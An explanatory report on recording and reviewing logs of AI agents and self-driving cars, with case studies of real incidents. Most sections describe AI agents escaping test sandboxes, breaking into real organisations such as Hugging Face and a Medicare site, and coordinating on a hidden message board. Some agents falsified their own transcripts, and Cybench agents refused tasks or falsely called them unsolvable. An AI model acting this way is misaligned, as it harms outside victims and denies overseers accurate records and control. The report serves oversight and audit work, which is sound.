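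Developers must also decide what the system does when it cannot record. The email agent can stop sending emails. A car cannot stop in the middle of a junction, so it needs enough local storage to keep recording until it reaches a safe place.

Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. A clock that runs 20 parts per million slow loses about 1.7 seconds a day, and after a week it could make an approval seem to come after the email it authorized. Numbering the entries preserves their order within one component but not between components. In a car, a technician can check for clock errors by pressing the brake pedal and flashing a light at a camera at the same moment, then comparing the two timestamps.

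The UN working group has agreed on wording for power and communication failures, but not yet for fire-resistant storage. The summaries of its March and May sessions, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, report no agreement on fire. Until there is a rule, a manufacturer can reduce the risk of losing the recording by sending a copy out of the car after a collision. If compressed to one-fiftieth of its size, the 14-second recording from the earlier example takes up 134 MB and needs nearly two minutes to send at 10 megabits per second. A fire or a damaged aerial could interrupt the transfer, so the car should send the small permanent records first.

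### Running the deployment recorder during tests

Recording uses processor time, memory and storage, which can slow a system and change how it behaves. For example, a camera image might reach the driving software late, or an agent's tool call might exceed a time limit. Developers who add the deployment recorder after testing therefore release a slightly different system from the one they tested.

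For agents, the delay seems small. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, with one call in 20 taking more than 14.7 milliseconds and one in 100 more than 23.1. Besides recording, these times include extracting the text from a tool call, sending it to the checking service and back, scanning it for signs of risk, and applying the policy rules. The same process produces signed records. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from a company that makes a similar product, reports a median of 0.71 milliseconds for the recording step alone.

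At 8.3 milliseconds a call, a run with 200 tool calls would take about 1.7 seconds longer. The Aegis measurements come from consecutive calls, so they do not show what happens when thousands of agents use the recorder at once. Developers should repeat the measurements at the busiest traffic they expect. Developers of self-driving cars need their own measurements, because driving software may have only a fraction of a second to process each image.

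Running the deployment recorder beside the full test recorder also shows whether the real log matches the one the developer produced by deleting data from the full log. If a field is missing from the real log, the software does not follow the design. But the full recorder adds its own delays, so the developer should repeat some tests with the deployment recorder alone.

### Hash chains, signatures and separate recorders

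Even a complete log is weak evidence if someone could have changed it unnoticed. A hash chain makes changes visible by including the hash of each entry in the next one. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent drafted an email | None | 4f1 |
| 2 | Manager refused it | 4f1 | b27 |
| 3 | Agent sent it | b27 | 90c |

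The software computes each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes "refused" to "approved" in entry 2, that entry's hash might change from b27 to e6d. Entry 3 still contains b27, so the chain no longer matches.

A forger who can rewrite the whole file can alter an entry and recompute every later hash. To guard against this, the recorder digitally signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, the forger cannot sign the altered entries.

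Removing entries from the end of the log is easier. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which a signed chain exposed changed entries but not the deletion of the latest ones, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If the recorder sends the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party every minute, a forger can remove at most the last minute of entries unnoticed.

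Signatures are of little use if the agent's own software holds the key, because the software can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. Dai and colleagues showed the same weakness in a hash chain. They altered a coding agent's software to falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the others. The hash chain passed its check every time. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is developing a signing tool, recommends keeping both the key and the stored records out of the agent's reach.

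Dai and colleagues therefore added a recorder outside the agent's software. It logged everything that passed between the software and the model, as well as the programs that started and the files that changed. They compared this record with the agent's own log under rules fixed in advance. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted.

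For the email agent, the outside recorder could be a gateway that every email must pass through. In a car, it could read braking signals directly from the vehicle's internal network instead of relying on the driving software to report them. The operator can still falsify the records if it controls the recorder, so a copy held by someone else is valuable. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model supplier's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside recorder's copies. A deployer with a zero-retention agreement gives up this check in return for privacy.

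No chain or signature can reveal an event that nobody recorded. Suppose an agent logs three approved emails and sends a fourth, unapproved email without logging it. Its log, including the signatures, is identical to that of an agent that sent only three, so nobody can distinguish the two cases from the log alone. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses this argument to prove that an agent's own records can never establish that it followed a rule every time. A gateway that counted four emails would expose the gap, but it might not show who sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account. The gateway should therefore also record which program sent each email.

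### When to return to fuller recording

A log that passed these checks before release may become inadequate when the system or its surroundings change. The operator should decide beforehand which changes require a return to full recording and when that recording can stop.

| Change | What to keep in full | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model, software, tools or instructions | All runs of the new version | After 3,000 runs and at least a week |
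| New place or task | All runs in that place or on that task | After 3,000 runs that cover its usual conditions |
| Limited release | All runs | When the reduced log passes the test on failures from the release |
| Incident | The affected run, and new runs that resemble it | When investigators have found the cause and tested the repair |

The 3,000 runs give a 95 per cent chance of capturing at least one example of a fault that affects one run in a thousand. The email agent might complete them in a few hours, so the one-week minimum ensures that the records also include weekends and quiet periods. For a car that moves to a snowier city, 3,000 summer trips would not be enough.

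After an incident, the legal hold comes first, because keeping more from future runs cannot recover a trace that the system deletes that night.

A model supplier may update a hosted model without changing its name, so a new system fingerprint should count as a new version. The agent must have no control over the recording level, and the log should include every change to that level.

If the agent's software already holds each full trace for a short time, the operator can keep fuller records just by postponing deletion, which leaves the agent's timing unchanged. A car may have to write and store far more data, so its developers should also test it with fuller recording before release. Fuller recording also captures more about customers and passers-by, so it should end automatically on a set date unless a named person extends it and records the reason.

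## Reviewing the logs

An operator can store far more than its staff can read, so recording and reviewing need separate budgets. A small reviewing budget is a poor reason to record less, because reviewers who ask the wrong question can return to the stored traces later with a better one, but nobody can record a run after it has ended.

### From a question to a detector

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give an order of work for reviewing more logs than people can read. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their steps, slightly adapted for an audit, are:

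1. State the question.
2. Put the logs in a database that reviewers can search and filter.
3. Read a sample by hand.
4. Narrow the question to an event that a reader could recognise, and write a definition of it.
5. Build an automatic detector for that event.
6. Measure the detector's errors against labels from human reviewers.
7. Run the detector on all the logs and act on the results.

For the email agent, the question might be "Does the agent disclose personal data to the wrong people?" Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs from the database, which suits a benchmark. An auditor should keep them, because the agent may have crashed or somebody may have halted it.

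The sample read by hand should include some random runs and some that look odd. Dubois and colleagues suggest including runs of different lengths, runs that hit an error or a limit, and runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly. A reviewer can cover more traces by reading only the start and end of some.

Reading the logs also turns up cases that the definition of disclosure has to cover. For example, the agent might send a customer her own account number, or send it to an employee who already has access to her file. If the definition leaves these cases out, two reviewers will label them differently, and nobody can measure the detector's errors. The definition should include examples that count as disclosure and examples that don't.

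The detector can be a simple text search or a language model that applies the definition. Models sometimes report things that aren't in the trace, so Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring an explanation and citations of the relevant lines with each verdict. They also recommend splitting long traces, because models tend to miss material in the middle.

The people who label runs for step 6 should not see the detector's verdicts. They also need to label some runs that the detector passed, since checking only its alarms can't reveal what it missed. The operator has to measure the errors again after switching to a different model.

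### Measured error rates

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the steps with Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles. Agents attempted each puzzle ten times and scored lower than expected. The researchers read some of the low-scoring runs and found agents that refused important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such runs but missed refusals that were worded differently.

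The team then had a language model judge the traces using four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent resists but makes real progress), indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (the agent never attempts the task). In early trials, the model sometimes continued the puzzle instead of judging the trace, until the researchers clarified its role in the instructions.

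On 400 labelled samples, the detector identified whether the agent had refused with an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The detector chose the correct category from the four 99.0 per cent of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the model being validated but attributes these scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved them.

These results are excellent, but refusals are fairly easy to detect. A refusal is usually visible in the text, and the researchers considered it objective enough for a single researcher to label the samples. In the results, they found agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and tested the detector on the same validation set again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a stricter check that uses labelled runs that played no part in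 refining the definition.

Models do much worse on harder questions. In Zhu and Pu's experiment, described earlier, models with full traces found the decisive step in only 10 to 24 per cent of unplanned agent failures. An operator therefore can't assume a model that recognises refusals will also recognise leaks.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that a model which reviews logs needs its own reviewer, and so on without end. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible for refusals, but less convincing when the reviewer has to work out why something went wrong. In either case, human labels stop the regress.

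### Why the same detector behaves differently in deployment

Suppose a detector for leaked personal data catches 95 per cent of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The table shows how it would perform on a test campaign and on a million deployed runs, assuming a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm.

| | Test campaign | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
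| Bad runs | 40 | 10 |
| True alarms | 38 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | About 2 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 95% | 0.9% |
| Time to check every alarm | 10 hours | 252 hours |

The detector is equally accurate in both settings. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of runs that are bad. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

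*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In the tests, *b* is 2 per cent, so false alarms hardly matter. In deployment, it is 0.001 per cent, and even a tiny *f* produces far more false alarms than there are bad runs. If the million runs are one day's traffic, the operator would need about 32 people working eight hours a day to check the alarms, and they would spend over 99 per cent of their time on harmless runs.

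For half the alarms in deployment to be true, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 105,000 harmless runs. An ordinary set of labelled runs is too small to confirm a rate that low before release. Even if all 400 refusal samples had been harmless and the detector had raised no alarms on them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent, or 7,500 false alarms in a million harmless runs.

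After release, the false-alarm rate is easy to measure. If a million runs produce 1,000 alarms, the rate can't be much above 0.1 per cent. The detection rate becomes hard to measure, because there are so few bad runs. The operator can plant copies of known bad traces among the real ones and see how many the detector finds. If it finds all 20 planted traces, its detection rate for traces of that kind is probably at least 86 per cent, but this test covers only failures that somebody has already thought of.

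### Second-stage review and severity

A fast first detector can pass its alarms to a slower, more careful second one, so that people review only the alarms the second one keeps. Suppose the second detector keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms in the deployment example and 5 per cent of the false ones. About 8.6 true and 50 false alarms remain, and checking them takes 15 hours instead of 252. However, the two detectors together catch 85.5 per cent of bad runs, down from 95 per cent with the first detector alone.

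Anthropic searched in two stages for cases in which its models had reached real systems during security tests. The first stage scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. In the second, Claude reviewed the selected transcripts. The search found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

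Finding known incidents again is a useful but limited test, because the company could design the search with them in mind. The results also depend on which transcripts are searched. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts used an AI agent to find the relevant ones, and the agent missed a set that included one of the four incidents.

A two-stage review helps less if the same evidence misleads both stages. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the incident that most concerned the company. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results one at a time, without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. One stage of a review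 should therefore examine only actions and tool results.

People should check the remaining alarms in order of expected harm, which is the chance that an alarm is true multiplied by the harm if it is. An alarm with a 90 per cent chance of revealing a rude email can wait behind one with a 5 per cent chance of revealing that the agent sent out 5,000 account numbers. Alarms about ongoing harm should move up the list. People should estimate the chance that an alarm is true from how often past alarms of the same type were true, because, as Dubois and colleagues warn, models can be bad at judging their own confidence.

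Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. A reviewer who has just closed 99 false alarms may well close the hundredth too quickly. The operator can record a reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a random sample, which should include some alarms from the bottom of the list.

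### What finding nothing means

Reviewers who find no bad runs in a random sample of *n* can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of bad runs is below about 3/*n*, by the rule used earlier for clean test logs. If they check 1,000 of a million deployed runs and all are clean, the limit is 0.3 per cent, so there could still be up to about 3,000 bad runs.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every bad run they see. If they catch only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*dn*). If they catch half, the limit from the same 1,000 clean runs would be about 6,000 bad runs.

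Ruling out rare failures by sampling takes a lot of reading. If ten runs in a million are bad, reviewers would need to check about 259,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A detector that covers every run works better for failures this rare, even though it makes mistakes.

The 3/*n* limit doesn't apply to the full set of runs if a trigger selected the ones available for review. Suppose the email agent's rules save 15,000 of the million runs because they contained an error or a blocked action. Reviewers read 1,000 of these at random and find no leaks. They can conclude that the 15,000 probably contain fewer than about 45 leaks. They have learned nothing about the other 985,000 runs, which include any in which an email passed all the checks but still leaked something. Those runs need their own random sample, and even if reviewers read 1,000 of them and found no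 leaks, the 985,000 could still contain about 2,955.

A lack of alarms may also mean that the detector was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled the filters on contractors' chats with Claude and the recording of anything the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The missing alarms looked like good behaviour, and Anthropic had to go back and check the raw transcripts. A personal blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic's later review found no evidence of concerning misuse.

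The operator should record how many runs the detector examined each day, as well as how many alarms it raised. A million runs without an alarm is evidence, but if the number of runs is unknown, the lack of alarms might mean that the detector examined nothing. Planting traces that should trigger an alarm would also expose this fault within a day. Reviewers should also count the runs whose logs lack a field needed to check a rule, since Nian and colleagues treat the rule as undecidable in that case, not as satisfied.

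### Who reviews, and what access they need

| Reviewer | What they are well placed to judge | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why the system acted as it did, and how to repair it | Full traces, software versions and the means to replay decisions |
| Deployer | Whether the action was acceptable in this business | Its own traces, approvals and permissions, and the supplier's part of the trace |
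| Regulator | Whether the system followed the law | Logs on request, documentation and an explanation of the format |
| Outside auditor | Whether the developer's or deployer's own review is sound | A random sample that the auditor draws, all alarms including dismissed ones, and staff to question |

Kirgis and colleagues argue that deployers know best which risks matter, because their customers, industry and legal duties determine what counts as a failure. If an email reveals a customer's appointment, a developer might classify that as a minor error, while a clinic would consider it a serious breach. But deployers often can't see what the model supplier logged, so their contracts should give them access to those logs.

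Article 21 of the EU's AI Act will let authorities obtain a high-risk system's automatic logs by making a reasoned request, to the extent that the provider controls them. Where no such rule applies, an official request may achieve little. In a letter on Rep. Casar's website, members of the US Congress complained that Anthropic was unwilling to provide information they had requested about its security incidents.

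Outside auditors usually need the developer's agreement to get access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared unpublished information, such as how they used the models internally.

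Anthropic later signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Employees may share confidential information with METR, which can also read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. Access to those transcripts is especially valuable because an auditor who sees only the known incidents can't judge whether the company missed any.

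Who chooses the auditor also affects independence. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is better than letting managers choose who reviews their work, though the trust is still part of the company's governance.

If the developer picks the runs, the 3/*n* limit doesn't hold, just as with triggers. The developer can avoid this by giving the auditor a hash of the complete list of run identifiers before the auditor selects runs from it at random. The auditor also needs an independent count of runs, for example from billing records, to check that the list is complete. To protect the people in the traces, Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising the traces and controlling who can open them. Grouped summaries like Clio's can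 help an auditor choose questions, but the auditor needs the traces to answer them.

### Anthropic's figures for its internal agents

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers February to July and gives unusually detailed figures on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. The monitors are all Claude models, and they review that use after it has happened. The table is based on the account by ai.rud.is, and the figures are Anthropic's own.

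| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

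About half of the text from agent software reaches a monitor that reads both prompt and output. A second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 traces a week, which is a realistic number for researchers to read. An outsider can't calculate precision or a detection rate without knowing how many of the 50 are true problems and roughly how many the monitors missed.

According to ai.rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in traffic with 0.2 per cent monitoring coverage. A monitor that samples whole runs at that rate examines one run in 500. If it samples individual calls instead, it sees about two calls from a run of 1,000, which may not be enough to recognise an attack.

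These figures also don't include a typical delay between an action and its review. One of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The company has since added a classifier to its security tests. If an agent tries to escape the test environment, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended the later monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, so the percentages in the table may already be out of date.

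Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. It describes these weaknesses only in the unredacted report, to keep the details out of search engines and training data. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the public can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The monitoring system has had some outside testing. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking it in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

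## What the records showed after real incidents

Investigators have had to rely on records like these in at least six cases since 2018. Two were car crashes, which everyone knew about at once, so the difficulty was getting and interpreting the data. In the other four, software agents reached real computer systems during tests, and some of the organisations running the tests did not find out for weeks or months.

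### Tempe: a test car with detailed logs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated system was active. An operator was behind the wheel to supervise it.

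The driving system recorded what its sensors detected and how its software classified it. The radar and lidar first registered Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, according to Just Auto's summary of the board's preliminary findings. The software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and failed to predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely.

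At 43 miles per hour, a car covers about 115 metres in six seconds and 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 26 metres. The car therefore had room to stop when it first detected her but not when it recognised the danger.

The changing classifications were the most valuable part of this record because they showed that the sensors had worked and that the software had failed to interpret what they detected. If the log had kept only the last classification, it would have shown a bicycle entering the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, and an investigator might have concluded that Herzberg appeared too suddenly for any driver to react. Investigators also found that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

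Data about the road could not show what the operator was doing. Tempe police determined separately that she was watching a television programme, according to press reports at the time. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Findings like these need evidence about how the company worked, which a sensor log doesn't provide.

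Uber held the data because the driving system was its own, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, used the data and published the results. Fortune (2019) reports that the board released more than 400 pages of documents on 5 November 2019, nearly 20 months after the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the automated system in 16 pages, so outsiders could examine the evidence as well as the board's conclusions.

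### Key Largo: a customer's car with missing data

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S in ordinary use went through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tesla was on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and injured him. The driver, George McGee, said he had looked away from the road to retrieve a dropped phone.

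The car's recorder seems to have worked well. According to Electrek's account of the trial transcript, the car packaged sensor video, internal network data and crash-recorder data into one file within about three minutes. It sent the file to Tesla's server and then deleted its own copy. Police tried repeatedly to get this data. An engineer working for the victims' side later examined the car's Autopilot computer and recovered evidence of the upload.

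Electrek accuses Tesla of years of deception. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides Leon family claimed at the 2025 trial that the company had hidden or lost key evidence. Tesla denies hiding anything. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the company said it had made a mistake, while The Spokesman-Review reports that it said it could not find the data. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

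Some of the testimony fits Tesla's explanation. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), the Tesla technician who tried to retrieve the data for the Florida Highway Patrol said he had never done this before and it was outside his expertise. He also said nobody in the service department had permission to retrieve Autopilot logs. This could explain why his attempt failed, but not why Tesla, which had received the file within minutes, could not find it on its own server.

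The jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame for the collision. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) attributes the $243 million figure to the victims' spokesperson. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was entirely at fault because drivers must stay in control even when Autopilot is on. Tesla on Trial, an unofficial tracker, lists the judgment as appealed. The jury's division of blame does not settle whether Tesla hid the data or lost it.

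Investigators learned much more from the test car in Tempe than police did from the customer's car in Key Largo, although both cars had recorded detailed data. At Key Largo, the trigger fired and the upload succeeded, but deleting the local copy left the only complete file with a company that might have to pay damages. The victims' side could challenge the company's account only because the car's computer still existed. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurers to hold a wrecked car until someone has established what happened.

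A manufacturer could prevent this kind of dispute by keeping the car's copy until an investigator confirms that the upload is complete and readable. The car could also give its owner a reference number for every crash file it sends, so that the owner knows the file exists and the company knows which one to look for.

### Hugging Face: warnings before the breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of their safeguards and ran them as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, also took part,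 with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI held the agents' transcripts, the alerts from its security tools and the files that agents had left in a shared software store. It had several chances to act on them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still did not recognise the board's significance in early July |
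| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to the security test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The software store had failed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control | OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its contents and built a new one, and tests resumed on 7 July |
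| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving internal accounts | OpenAI investigated and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The two companies could then establish that they were investigating the same incident.

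By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this and says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What 70,000 messages revealed

OpenAI also gave outsiders access to the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that contained the agents' reasoning.

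The team established from the messages that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. The messages also showed that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that others passed its tasks on. When the team checked 30 transcripts at random, nine of those agents had received work that came from that agent.

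The reasoning text helped explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours they had found another way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As the team understood it, OpenAI had not implemented this check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to have attacked primarily to find out how the scorer worked.

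OpenAI's report gives a simpler explanation: the models were trying to find or steal the solutions. METR's is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept going. But it depends partly on the agents' stated reasons, which may be incomplete. Both explanations fit the same actions against Hugging Face, so an investigator without the messages and the reasoning would have had little chance of telling which was right.

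### The limits of METR's investigation

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the board. Some of these were already in the first set.

To check whether they had collected enough transcripts, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent action that produced each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts covered only a little over 90 per cent, because most had small gaps. A sample of 100 gives a rough estimate, since about 3 per cent of all messages could come from missing agents even if every sampled message had a match. Other auditors could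 still use this check wherever two sets of records describe the same events.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team had to reconstruct the missing times, and tested its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Recording the time of every action would have avoided this work.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The cases the team found were small, easily recognised experiments, and it saw no sign of successful large-scale tampering. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

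The investigators could not rule out that agents had deleted evidence. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. The investigators consider it unlikely that agents changed the messages in a way that mattered. A separate recorder that the agents couldn't reach would have given them a firmer basis for this conclusion.

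Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators found no specific case of lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed one.

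Their mandate was also narrow. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's handling of the warnings. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the team reports that it noted every important redaction. The review therefore gives some independent support to the findings about the agents' behaviour, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what comes from the company itself.

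### Anthropic: a search of old test records

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 security-test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July. Staff found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all the company's security tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

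The incidents happened during tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, an outside company. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a third organisation's application.

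The transcripts helped Anthropic compare how the models responded to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. A log of network connections alone would have shown three similar intrusions. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but rightly adds that three isolated incidents cannot establish this.

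Keeping every test transcript made these discoveries possible, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. But the transcripts had gone unused for up to four months, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found the problem sooner by monitoring the logs in real time or reviewing them more thoroughly. This first search also missed the fourth incident, which the company found in August.

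Anthropic notified all three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. The software registry's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but this did not lead anyone to trace it to Anthropic. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts, the break-ins might never have been discovered.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

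The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident much sooner. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test. AISI reports that it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for at most about three days.

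The institute then reviewed the records of all 122 runs. In 10 of them, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. CyberScoop reports that the models in the test included Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

Out-Law explains that the institute had given these agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities, so they had not escaped from an isolated environment. About 8 per cent of the runs contained an unsanctioned action, but this rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 because the tests differed and Anthropic's total covers many kinds of evaluation.

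The monitor that raised the alarm watched network traffic, so it did not depend on anyone reading or understanding the agents' transcripts. It could detect unusual outgoing traffic, but the institute needed the records of the runs to count the actions and identify their targets. The alarm led people to examine those records within days, while the other agent tests had nothing to prompt such an early review.

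### Medicare: a test that reached a government website

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said the activity occurred during "an internal evaluation", which would make it a test rather than training or customer use.

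The agent turned to the Medicare site after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Documents the government tabled in parliament in November give more detail about what it did there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email from OpenAI's security team reporting that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, personal information or passwords.

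Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare incident during a review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. The company attributes the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

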